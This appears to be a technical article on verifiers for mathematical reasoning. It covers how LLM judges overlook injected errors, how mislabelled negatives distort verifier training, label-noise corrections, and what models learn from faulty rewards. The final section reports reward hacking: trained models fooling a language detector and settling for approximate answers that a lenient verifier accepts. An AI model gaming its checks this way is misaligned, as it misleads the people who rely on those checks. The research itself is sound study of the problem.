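Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. The paired design supports this result, because each judge graded the same solutions with and without the edit. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, so they weren't approving everything. R1-distill approved most of those solutions, and it was inconsistent even on unedited ones, giving split verdicts on 22% of those that received three verdicts.

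However, harmless edits would produce the same result. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether the later steps used the edited numbers, so the contamination rate is unknown.

Even so, a fairly high rate of harmless edits wouldn't explain why the judges approved edited solutions about as often as unedited ones. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the edits changed approval by at most 1.5 percentage points, based on the 95% confidence interval. If half of the edits were harmless and the judges approved those as often as unedited solutions, the other half could have lowered approval by at most 3 points. V4-Flash could have caught half of the real errors only if more than 96% of the edits were harmless. Long solutions contain many guesses and abandoned attempts, but the edits also made little difference on the Portuguese exam questions, where the solutions were much shorter.

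It is harder to decide what should count as an error. The program changed one number and left the following steps as they were, so they may continue from the original value, as if a solver wrote "7 × 8 = 54" and then "56 + 4 = 60". A lenient reader would take the 54 for a typo, as Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge. However, the judges' instructions required a solution "free of errors in reasoning" and listed arithmetic mistakes among the errors to look for. The result is good evidence that these judges don't follow that instruction, but weaker evidence that they would miss an error that the rest of the solution depends on.

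The cut solutions are also ambiguous. If a solver reached the answer early and spent the last quarter of the solution checking it, deleting that quarter would leave a complete and correct solution. But the edit leaves a visible break in the text, which could make a judge suspicious even if the reasoning were complete.

The two edits that change the answer avoid these problems, because a solution with a wrong final answer is wrong whatever the steps contain. Putting the wrong answer throughout the solution damages more of the reasoning than changing it only at the end, but it made V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 more likely to approve the solution. These two judges seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. R1-distill was less likely to approve when the wrong answer appeared throughout, as was V4-Flash on the problems from the Turkish mathematics olympiad.

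In the same audit, with 64 attempts per problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered older models' scores by an average of 19.7 points but newer models' by only 4.1. The judge, Qwen3.6, approved 61.6% of the older models' solutions that reached the correct answer and 94.8% of the newer models'. The newer models may well reason better, but these results can't establish that because the judge overlooks errors in the steps.

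These judges are not the strongest available, and the audit covers only mathematics. But Taşaltı and colleagues cite another 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, in which frontier models rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had invalid reasoning but a valid answer.

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how its judge responds to errors injected into the reasoning while the final answer stays correct. If approval doesn't fall, they argue, the metric can't distinguish sound reasoning from corrupted reasoning. That follows only if the edits are real errors, because a good judge should still approve solutions with harmless edits. Checking a random sample by hand would show whether the edits are real errors, with far less work than checking all 720.

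## What mislabelled negatives do to a verifier in theory

Mislabelling correct steps at random lowers all of a verifier's scores by the same proportion, so anyone who knows that proportion can easily correct them by dividing every score by the same number. This correction doesn't work if some kinds of correct step are mislabelled more often than others, which can reverse the verifier's ranking of steps.

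### Random mislabelling

Let p be the true probability that a step is correct, given everything the verifier can see. Let r be the share of correct steps that carry the label "incorrect". Assume for now that these are a random selection of the correct steps, and that no wrong step carries the label "correct". A step then gets the label "correct" only if it is correct, which has probability p, and escapes mislabelling, which has probability 1 − r:

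chance of the label "correct" = (1 − r) × p.

Verifiers are usually trained to minimize log loss, which for a score v is −ln v if the step is labelled "correct" and −ln(1 − v) if it is labelled "incorrect". If a share q of similar steps is labelled "correct", the average loss is −q ln v − (1 − q) ln(1 − v), which is lowest when v = q. If a share p of these steps is actually correct, and a share r of the correct ones is mislabelled "incorrect", then q = (1 − r)p. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the verifier learns to give the step a score of (1 − r)p instead of p.

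*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the same result for data in which only some of the positive examples are labelled. One of its examples is medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A disease missing from the list may just be undiagnosed, so a model that treats every patient without a diagnosis as healthy will underestimate everyone's risk.

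Suppose a verifier trains on 10,000 steps labelled correct and 10,000 labelled incorrect, with a contamination rate of 20%, meaning that 2,000 of the steps labelled incorrect are in fact correct. The data then contains 12,000 correct steps, so r, the share of correct steps that are mislabelled, is one sixth. A step that is certainly correct scores 5/6, or about 0.83. If the verifier accepts steps that score above 0.5, a step needs a true probability of being correct above 0.6 to pass, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

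Training discourages scores above 0.83 for correct steps. If the verifier gave every correct step 0.99, its loss would be 0.01 on the correctly labelled ones and 4.6 on the mislabelled ones, averaging 0.78. Giving them all 0.83 lowers the average to 0.45.

The effect depends on the mix of labels as well as the contamination rate:

| Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect | Contamination rate | r | Score of a perfect step | True probability needed to pass 0.5 |
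|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6% | 5.7% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 53% | 34.6% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 2.2% | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The 6% and 53% are the contamination rates from the earlier example, before and after keeping only the edits that a good critic missed. In the last row, the extra correct steps dilute the same 2,000 mislabelled ones so much that they have little effect. If r exceeds one half, no step can score above 0.5, and the verifier rejects every step.

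Multiplying every score by 5/6 doesn't change how single steps rank against each other. A developer who knows r can recover the true probabilities by dividing each score by 1 − r, or keep the scores as they are and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.42.

The threshold moves because only correct steps are mislabelled. If equal shares of correct and wrong steps were mislabelled, a step with a true probability of 0.5 would still score 0.5. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proved that 0.5 remains the right threshold even if the error rate varies between inputs, as long as the rate is always below one half and the same for both labels. Injected errors don't meet the last condition, because wrong steps are never mislabelled.

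### Why long solutions suffer

A small reduction in each step's score compounds when the verifier multiplies the scores. If r is one sixth, a solution of ten correct steps scores (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16. Even with a contamination rate of 6% and equal numbers of the two labels, it scores only 0.56.

The mislabelled negatives may therefore change the ranking of whole solutions, even though they preserve the ranking of single steps. For example, a three-step solution with two perfect steps and one that has a 30% chance of being correct scores (5/6)³ × 0.3, or about 0.17, slightly more than the perfect ten-step solution. With clean labels, the three-step solution would score 0.3 and the ten-step solution would score 1.

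Solutions of the same length keep their order, because each score is multiplied by the same factor. So do partial solutions in a beam search that compares them at equal numbers of steps. Using the average or the lowest step score avoids the problem, since a perfect solution then scores 0.83 whatever its length. Anyone who knows r can also correct for this by dividing each step's score by 5/6 before multiplying.

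### When some correct steps are likelier to be mislabelled

The value of r probably varies between correct steps, although the analysis so far assumed it was constant, because harmless edits tend to take certain forms, such as changed boundary comparisons and rewordings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, calls an error systematic when it depends on a property of the response, such as its format. Mislabelled edits are likely to be systematic in this sense.

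The formula still holds for each step, but r now depends on the step. Suppose the training data has 1,000 correct steps in an unusual form, such as "n is less than 4" where most solvers would write "n is at most 3". Solvers wrote 400 of them, which are labelled "correct". The other 600 are injected errors that turned out to be correct steps, but they are still labelled "incorrect". For this form r is 0.6, so a step written this way scores 0.40 even if it is certainly correct.

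Compare a doubtful step in an ordinary form, with a true probability of 0.5 and an r of 0.05:

| Step | True probability | r | Score | Score ÷ 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unusual form | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Doubtful, ordinary form | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.57 |

The verifier now scores the doubtful step above the correct one, so any threshold that accepts the correct step also accepts the doubtful one. Dividing the scores by the average factor of 5/6 doesn't change their order. Adding ordinary correct steps to the training data would lower the average r but leave r at 0.6 for the unusual form.

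Uneven mislabelling doesn't always reverse a ranking. If the less certain of two correct-looking steps is also more likely to be mislabelled, both factors lower its score and the ranking stays the same. Bekker and Davis call this the probabilistic gap assumption. It suits many kinds of human labelling, such as medical diagnosis, where diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. Menon and colleagues tested a similar case with handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels mostly for the digits that were hardest to tell apart. With 16% of the labels flipped, a simple classifier still got 98.7% of new digits right, compared with 99.6% when almost none were flipped.

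Injected errors break this assumption. "n is less than 4" is easy to judge for anyone who knows that n is an integer. It has a high r because the editor often makes that kind of change, not because the step is doubtful. Selecting for edits that a verifier fails to flag makes this worse, because the most obviously correct edits are then the most likely to enter the data as negatives.

### Why training can favour the editor's habits

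In the earlier pair, "n is at most 3" is labelled correct and "n is less than 4" is labelled incorrect. A verifier that judges only the mathematics has to give both the same score. The best such score is 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on each, and the verifier can lower the average loss only by using the wording.

The updates to the model lead to the same conclusion. The first example raises the weight of every feature it contains, and the second lowers the weight of every feature it contains. In a simple model that scores both at 0.5, these changes are equal in size, so they cancel for every feature the steps share, including their correctness. The net effect is to raise the weight of "at most" and lower the weight of "less than". *ARHN* describes a similar conflict in document retrieval, where mislabelled negatives push a model away from relevant passages.

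A pair with a real error is different, because both the mathematics and the wording can explain the labels. But the wording explains the labels of both kinds of pair. Here is how two idealised verifiers would do on the 20,000 steps from the first example:

| Verifier | Average loss at 0% contamination | Average loss at 20% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every correct step | 0 | 0.27 |
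| Recognises every edited step | 0 | 0 |

With clean labels, a verifier that judges correctness perfectly has the same loss as one that recognises edits perfectly, so there is already some risk that a verifier will learn to recognise edits if that is easier than checking the mathematics. Mislabelled negatives give the perfect judge of correctness a higher loss than the perfect recogniser of edits, even if the latter can't do any mathematics.

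Real edits aren't perfectly recognisable, so the verifier with the lowest loss would probably use both kinds of evidence. Some editors leave stronger traces than others. A language model may overuse certain phrases or explain too much, and an edited step may not match the style of the steps around it.

Clark, Luong and colleagues considered a related risk when they built the language model *ELECTRA* (2020). In training, one model, the generator, fills in blanks in a text, and a second model, the discriminator, predicts which words are replacements. The best results came from generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. Clark and colleagues speculate that with a stronger generator, the discriminator may have to use many of its parameters to model the generator instead of the language. A stronger generator can also simply make the task too hard.

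Mislabelled negatives can also corrupt the training data of verifiers that explain their verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the written checks whose verdicts matched the labels, which is sensible when the labels are right. But suppose the correct statement "n is less than 4" is labelled "incorrect", and a model checks it eight times, accepting it seven times and inventing an error once. The filter would discard the seven sound checks, and the verifier would be trained on the one with the invented error.

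A direct remedy is to make the traces useless by having the same editor write harmless rewordings on purpose and labelling them correct. In the example of the unusual form, adding 2,400 such steps would lower r from 0.6 to 600/3,400, or about 0.18, and raise the score from 0.40 to 0.82. The rewordings must really be correct, or incorrect steps will be labelled correct.

### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to change the loss so that, on average, training on noisy labels is the same as training on clean ones. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives their general formula. When only correct steps can be mislabelled, it reduces to a simple rule. A step labelled incorrect keeps its usual loss. A step labelled correct has the loss

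(L₁ − r × L₀) / (1 − r),

where L₁ is its usual loss for the label "correct" and L₀ is the loss it would have for the label "incorrect".

A step that is really correct keeps its label with probability 1 − r and contributes the loss above. With probability r it is mislabelled and contributes L₀. Its average loss is therefore (L₁ − rL₀) + rL₀ = L₁, the same as with a clean label.

With r at one sixth, the corrected loss for a step labelled correct is 1.2L₁ − 0.2L₀, so each such step counts as 1.2 correct examples and minus 0.2 incorrect ones. 10,000 of these steps count as 12,000 correct examples and minus 2,000 incorrect ones. The minus 2,000 cancels the 2,000 mislabelled steps among the negatives, leaving the true totals of 12,000 correct and 8,000 incorrect.

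The correction makes the totals right without identifying which negatives are mislabelled, so it can work well on average while the verifier still memorises individual wrong labels. The corrected loss also subtracts L₀ for steps labelled correct. L₀ grows without limit as the verifier's score for such a step approaches 1, so a large model can push the corrected loss towards minus infinity just by memorising which steps have that label.

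Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method, which they call backward correction, to more than two classes. They also proposed forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. During training, it multiplies the verifier's score by 1 − r before comparing it with the label. A verifier that gives a perfect step a score of 1 then predicts the label "correct" with probability 0.83, the fraction of such steps that have that label. After training, the developer uses the score without multiplying it.

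Both methods need r. Patrini and colleagues tested them on datasets to which they had added wrong labels at known rates, once with the true rates and once with rates estimated from the noisy labels. These are the accuracies for forward correction under the heaviest noise:

| Task | Clean labels, no correction | Noisy labels, no correction | Corrected, true rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
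| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 87.8% | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

The correction recovers almost everything lost to the noise when it is given the true noise rates. When the rates are estimated, it does well on the film reviews, which, like a verifier's data, have only two labels, but it does not help on CIFAR-100. The tests also favoured the method, because the added noise was random within each class, as the theory assumes.

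Forward correction helped less on a million photographs of clothes with naturally occurring label errors. It raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though Patrini and colleagues calculated the error rates from 50,000 images with both clean and noisy labels. A network trained on only those 50,000 clean labels did much better, reaching 75.2%. Training on the noisy images with the correction and then on the clean ones gave 80.4%.

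Forward correction can also overfit. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a limit on how far the training loss may fall, because noisy labels imply a minimum loss even for the best model. In the running example, if correctness is always recognisable and the mislabelling is random, that minimum is the 0.27 in the table of idealised verifiers.

This minimum could also be used to test for surface traces. If a verifier's loss is well below 0.27 on examples it didn't train on, it can't have memorised their labels. The labels must be more predictable than random mislabelling allows, so something in the text must reveal the harmless edits. The test needs a reliable value for r, and a loss above the minimum wouldn't rule out traces.

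### Treating edits as unlabelled

The label on an unchecked edit records only that the edit was meant to introduce an error, so a developer could treat these edits as unlabelled and use methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data, which Bekker and Davis survey.

Some of these methods first look for reliable negatives. In the spy technique, the developer hides some known correct steps (the spies) among the edits and trains a model to separate the edits from the remaining correct steps. An edit that scores lower than every spy is probably a real error. The final verifier then trains on those edits and the known correct steps.

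The spy method assumes that errors look clearly different from correct work, so it tends to keep blatant errors and lose subtle ones. The editor's style can also mislead it. If the spies (known-correct steps mixed in with the synthetic errors) are ordinary steps written by solvers, a harmless edit may score below all of them because of its style alone. Harmless rewordings by the same editor would make better spies.

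Other methods keep every edit and use r to weight it. Bekker and Davis describe one by Elkan and Noto, which enters each unlabelled example twice, once as positive and once as negative, with weights that add up to 1. If a first model gives an edit the score v, the weight of its positive copy is

r / (1 − r) × v / (1 − v).

With r at one sixth, an edit that scores 0.83 gets a weight of 1, so it counts entirely as a correct step, while an edit that scores 0.40 gets a weight of only 0.13. These weights are right if r is one sixth for every correct step. But r is 0.6 for the unusual form, so a certainly correct edit of that form scores 0.40 and still counts as 87% wrong.

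The usual assumption in this field is that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. That fails here, because solvers wrote the labelled correct steps and the editor wrote the unlabelled ones. A developer who knows how r varies can fix this by using each step's own r in the corrected loss. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, report that allowing for such a bias improves classifiers even when its exact mechanism is unknown, although this requires further assumptions about what causes it.

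### Soft labels and relabelling

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 used in place of a firm "correct" or "incorrect". Giving every edit the same soft label of 0.2, because 20% of them are correct, doesn't work very well. It raises the score of steps that are certainly wrong from 0 to 0.2, but raises the score of steps that are certainly correct only from 0.83 to 0.87, so the gap between them shrinks.

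Soft labels are more useful when they vary between edits. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) argues for attaching a confidence score to each label when the noise depends on the input. For an injected error, the score could come from a separate judge or be the share of several checks that found the step wrong. The score helps only if it is lower for harmless edits than for real errors.

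The verifier can also revise its own training labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* trains a process reward model, then compares its score for each step with the step's label. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. The process then repeats. The reasoning is that when few labels are wrong, a large disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction.

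This method should work when wrong labels are rare among similar steps. A correct step in an ordinary form might score 0.95, so the method would raise a wrong label of 0 to 0.95. But it can make the labels worse where wrong ones cluster. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a correct step in the unusual form scores 0.40. The 600 mislabelled steps differ from their label by only 0.40, so they stay at 0. The 400 correctly labelled steps differ by 0.60, so the method lowers their labels from 1 to 0.40. The average label for this form falls from 0.40 to 0.16, and the next verifier will be even more likely to reject it.

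Relabelling by a stronger model avoids this feedback, provided that the stronger model doesn't have the same habits. Suppose it recognises 80% of the harmless edits but also mistakes 2% of the real errors for correct steps. In the running example, it would correct 1,600 of the 2,000 mislabelled negatives and wrongly relabel 160 of the 8,000 errors:

| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
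| Correct steps labelled incorrect | 2,000 of 12,000 | 400 of 12,000 |
| Wrong steps labelled correct | 0 of 8,000 | 160 of 8,000 |
| Score of a certainly correct step | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Score of a certainly wrong step | 0 | 0.02 |
| Product over ten perfect steps | 0.16 | 0.71 |

If the stronger model's mistakes are random, that is a large improvement with little harm. If most of the 400 remaining mislabelled steps share one form that the stronger model mislabels, the verifier will keep rejecting that form even though the average looks good. The 160 wrongly relabelled errors are also likely to be subtle.

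Some relabelling needs no judgement. When *ELECTRA*'s generator happens to fill a blank with the original word, the word is labelled "original" instead of "replaced". Clark and colleagues found that this labelling moderately improved results. The equivalent for injected errors is to compare each edit with its source and never label an unchanged step incorrect. This rule makes almost no mistakes, but it misses every harmless edit that changes even one character, including "n is less than 4".

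*Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies language models that learn by filling in blanks. If the original text has "primary function" and the model predicts "main function", standard training counts the prediction as wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked up synonyms in a dictionary and ignored the loss whenever the prediction was a synonym of the original word. Such synonyms made up about 1.5% of the predictions counted as wrong and appeared in about 7% of the text sequences. The researchers expect the real rate of acceptable predictions to be higher, because they counted only synonyms.

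The correction raised the average score of a small *ELECTRA* model on a set of language tests from 80.4 to 81.4, and that of a larger one from 87.7 to 88.4. A second method, which doesn't need a dictionary, penalised predictions less when they were close in meaning to the original word. With this method, the models scored 81.9 and 88.3.

Ignoring a doubtful example is safer than relabelling it, because whether two phrases are equivalent depends on context. "Main" can replace "primary" in "primary function" but not in "primary school", and "less than 4" can replace "at most 3" only for integers. A list of equivalent phrases could therefore hide real errors.

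### Why noisy labels can't reveal the noise rate

Most of these corrections need r, which cannot be estimated from the training labels without further assumptions. The labels determine only the product (1 − r)p, and many combinations of r and p give the same product.

Suppose 12,000 training steps all look sound to the verifier, and 10,000 of them carry the label "correct". Two explanations fit equally well:

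- All 12,000 steps are correct, and 2,000 of them carry the wrong label. Then p is 1 and r is one sixth.
- Every label is right, and 2,000 of the steps contain errors that the verifier can't see. Then p is five sixths and r is 0.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help the developer tell the two explanations apart, because both predict the same labels however many steps there are. But the developer should raise the scores if the first explanation is right, and leave them alone if the second is. Similarly, if 60% of the steps with an unusual phrasing are labelled "incorrect", all of those steps could be correct and 60% mislabelled, or 60% could actually be wrong.

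The labels do set an upper limit on r. Since p can't exceed 1, no score can exceed 1 − r, so a highest score of 0.83 means r is at most one sixth. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, use such a limit as their estimate because, they argue, some examples will usually reach it. This assumes that some steps are certainly correct. Patrini and colleagues make the same assumption when they estimate r from "perfect examples".

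Verifier data surely contains some steps that are certain to be correct, such as 2 + 2 = 4, but estimating the noise rate from the highest-scoring step is fragile because one overconfident score can ruin the estimate. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) instead select a group of examples that almost all have the same true label and measure how often the other label appears in the group. A larger group reduces random error but includes less certain examples, which bias the estimate. If no group is nearly pure, some bias remains however much data there is.

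A weaker assumption, called irreducibility, is that the errors don't include a subgroup that looks just like correct work. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) shows why something like it is necessary. If 2,000 of 10,000 edits look exactly like correct steps, someone could count 1,000 of them as correct and the other 1,000 as disguised errors. Irreducibility rules out the disguised errors. But editors of training data try to make errors look like correct work, and the better they succeed, the less a verifier's developer can rely on this assumption. Even when it holds, estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021).

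All of these methods estimate one r, or one for each class. If r varies with the input, a perfect example reveals only the r of examples like itself. Nobody can work out the r for "n is less than 4" from how often 2 + 2 = 4 is mislabelled. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) handles this by assuming that similar inputs have similar noise rates. In the example, however, "n is at most 3" and "n is less than 4" mean the same thing, yet r could be 0.05 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

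The dependable way to find r is to check a random sample of the edits. If 40 out of 200 are correct, the contamination rate is probably between 15% and 26%, which puts r between about 13% and 21% in the running example. This range is precise enough to show whether multiplying step scores is safe, but it describes an average over all kinds of edit. To learn whether r is much higher for boundary changes or rewordings, the developer has to sample each kind separately. At 200 checks per kind, 20 kinds would take 4,000 checks. The checks also have to be accurate, because even fairly good judges can greatly overestimate a low rate.

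## What happens in practice to verifiers and to the models they train

Injected errors don't always improve a verifier, but mislabelled negatives are probably not the main reason. A verifier that rejects correct work can hold back the models it trains. The harm depends largely on whether those models can find a form of correct work that the verifier accepts.

To measure the effect of mislabelling directly, a researcher would train the same verifier several times, varying only the share of edits that are still correct. The experiments on VersaPRM and on bug detectors changed several things at once, so their evidence is indirect. Qu and colleagues came closer by comparing checked and unchecked hard negatives in document retrieval, but their contamination rate was far higher than is usual for unchecked edits.

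### Why 73,829 extra errors did little for VersaPRM

VersaPRM scores reasoning in 14 subject areas, including mathematics, history and law. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 84,098 solutions to multiple-choice questions, with the first bad step in each, if any, marked by a language model. They used its scores to weight a vote among 16 solutions to each new question. The weighted vote was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a simple majority vote.

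Adding 73,829 injected errors to the training data brought no significant improvement overall, even though the training solutions contained only 47,163 steps labelled incorrect, against 440,217 labelled correct. One graph does show a benefit in the subjects furthest from mathematics when the PRM's scores were used to weight the vote.

Mislabelling is a weak explanation for this result. If 8% of the injected errors, or about 5,900, were still correct, they would make up only 1.3% of all the correct steps in the training data. By the formula for random mislabelling, a certainly correct step would then score about 0.99 instead of 1. Zeng and colleagues rate a solution by its lowest step score, so these small reductions wouldn't add up over a long solution. The harm would be greater if most of the mislabelled steps took the same few forms.

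The ordinary labels were probably a bigger source of mislabelled negatives. Zeng and colleagues checked 60 solutions in which the language model had found an error, and agreed with it on 70%. At that rate, about 14,000 of the 47,163 steps labelled incorrect are doubtful. Some of those steps may still be wrong, since the disagreement could be about an earlier error that the model missed. VersaPRM still improved the answers.

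The injected errors may have been redundant. VersaPRM started out as a PRM trained on PRM800K, so it had already learned from many human-labelled mistakes in mathematics before it was trained on the 47,163 new ones. That would explain why the injected errors seemed to help most in the subjects furthest from mathematics. The errors may also have been unrealistic, so that learning to spot them would help little with the mistakes solvers actually make.

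### Real errors of the wrong kind

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small language models to correct their own mistakes, in an experiment where mislabelling can have played very little part. They took correct worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, and inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of them. They followed each wrong step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.

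The program that made the multiplication errors had the correct step to compare them with. As written, a few of its rules could leave a number unchanged, for example by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 that happens to be 0, but even unfiltered, these cases would be fewer than 1% of the errors. The Sudoku errors are less certain to be wrong, because half of them were moves in cells where the rules didn't yet force a number, and such a guess can turn out to be right.

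Wu and colleagues also took care to make the multiplication errors realistic. They based them on mistakes that models had made, and for each of the three models tested, more than 95% of its natural errors turned up among 10,000 samples from the program. The trained models still recognised the injected errors much better than natural ones, which came from the same base model trained only on correct solutions:

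| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The training barely improved accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku, it helped two of the three models by about 10 percentage points and the third not at all.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context, unlike injected ones. The program that injected errors placed them at random, whereas a model makes mistakes at steps that are hard for it. Their results are good evidence that injected errors can be poor training data even when they are actually wrong. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a model may be unusually bad at noticing its own mistakes, so a separate verifier might do better.

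Richter (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, compared mutants with real bugs as training data for a bug detector. The real bugs came from about 33,000 fixes in public Python projects. The tests used 2,028 other real bugs, along with code assumed to be free of bugs:

| Training data | Real bugs located and repaired | False alarms on bug-free code |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants only | 25.1% | 33.4% |
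| Real bugs only | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| Mutants, then real bugs | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Mutants, then mutants of code with a freshly fixed bug | 27.7% | 27.7% |

Richter suspects that harmless mutants, such as some changes from `<=` to `!=`, caused some of the extra false alarms in the first row. They may have, but the detector trained only on real bugs also repaired half as many bugs, so it may have raised fewer alarms overall. Also, in the last row, a second round of training on mutants reduced false alarms by more than training on real bugs did. If harmless mutants were the main cause, more mutants of the same types should not have helped.

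The evidence that unrealistic errors affect training is stronger. After training on real bugs, the detector repaired many more real bugs, but the share of mutants it repaired fell from 77% to 67%, apparently because it no longer relied on some patterns that worked only on mutants. For bugs in arithmetic and similar operators, a detector trained only on real bugs repaired 31%, compared with 14% for one trained on a much larger number of mutants. Training on mutants worked far better for wrongly used variables, with 29% repaired compared with 7%.

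Performance improved with more mutants until Richter allowed over 100 per function, then fell. The mix of functions probably caused the drop. The average function had only 85 possible mutants, but some had many thousands, so a higher limit filled the training data with unusual code.

### Labels that nobody injected

Automatic labels on natural solutions can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues compared two PRMs built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on automatic labels from rollouts and the other on the human labels in PRM800K. On mathematics questions, weighting the vote with the first PRM raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.1%, and weighting it with the second raised it to 65.4%. The noisier rollout labels seem to have reduced the benefit without eliminating it, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

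Labelling by a model with a poor prompt can give a verifier far more mislabelled negatives to learn from than careless injection is likely to. Zeng and colleagues first gave their labelling model the correct answer to each question and definitions of good, OK and bad steps. They agreed with it on 83% of 30 solutions that it passed as fully correct. When they removed the answer and the definitions from the prompt, agreement on the same solutions fell to 7%. Most of these solutions were correct, so the model must have been finding errors in nearly all of them.

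### Is it worse to reject correct work or accept wrong work?

Mislabelled negatives push a verifier towards rejecting too much. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that existing PRMs mostly accept too much, and that this does more damage. On PRMBench, a strong open PRM rejected only 4.3% of the correct steps but accepted 69.3% of the errors. The second figure is somewhat unfair, because PRMBench counts true but redundant steps as errors. Agrawal and colleagues partly blame training data such as PRM800K, in which correct steps greatly outnumber errors.

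Their main argument concerns best-of-N. Suppose that a verifier simply accepts or rejects each candidate solution, and that the system picks one of the accepted solutions at random. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, α the share of wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and β the share of correct ones that it rejects. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

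p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

If the verifier never accepts wrong solutions, α is 0 and this limit is 1, as long as the verifier accepts at least some correct ones. False rejections then only increase the number of candidates needed. If 20% of the candidates are correct and the verifier rejects half of those, the chance that it accepts at least one correct solution is 81% with 16 candidates, compared with 97% for a perfect verifier. With 64 candidates it is over 99%. But if the verifier accepts some wrong solutions, the limit is below 1, and adding more candidates doesn't raise it.

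Agrawal and colleagues prove this for each kind of mistake on its own. Real verifiers make both, and then false rejections lower the ceiling too:

| Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Limit when 20% of candidates are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 45% |
| 30% | 50% | 29% |

The argument also assumes that each new candidate is another chance to get a correct solution accepted. If a verifier always rejects solutions of a certain form, and all the model's correct solutions to a problem take that form, sampling more won't get a correct one accepted.

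Agrawal and colleagues trained a PRM called PRISM to score the correct next step above an incorrect one. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, they paired the correct next step with a later step from the same solution, which they treated as a bad choice for the current position. This brought the total to about 220,000. The later step may well be true and may even follow from the problem, but it comes too early. For example, stating the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation would count as a bad next step.

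These negatives are therefore similar to mislabelled ones. It is reasonable to rank a premature step below the proper next step, but people read the PRM's score as a measure of correctness, and some of these steps are correct enough to deserve a high score. PRISM accepted 47.1% of the errors on PRMBench, down from 69.3%, but it rejected 12.7% of the correct steps, up from 4.3%. A version trained on 12,000 pairs without the premature steps accepted 60.6% of the errors and rejected 7.2% of the correct steps, so much of both changes came with the extra data.

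On balance, the trade-off seems to have been worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model using rewards from each PRM. The model trained with PRISM scored higher on grade-school problems (42.5% vs. 31.2%) and MATH500 (15.8% vs. 14.2%), but lower on olympiad problems (4.0% vs. 5.0%).

### What a model learns from a faulty reward

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model usually attempts each problem several times, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward score. A common method, GRPO, then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

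*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the correct reward. With a perfect verifier, their accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random mistakes mainly slowed the training down. According to Egashira and colleagues, one earlier study even argues that models can tolerate 40% of rewards being the wrong way round with little loss. Then they introduced mistakes that followed a pattern:

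| The verifier's fault | How the model responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting symbol for formulas | stopped using the symbol | delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector | longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close enough | settled for approximate answers | stuck below its potential |
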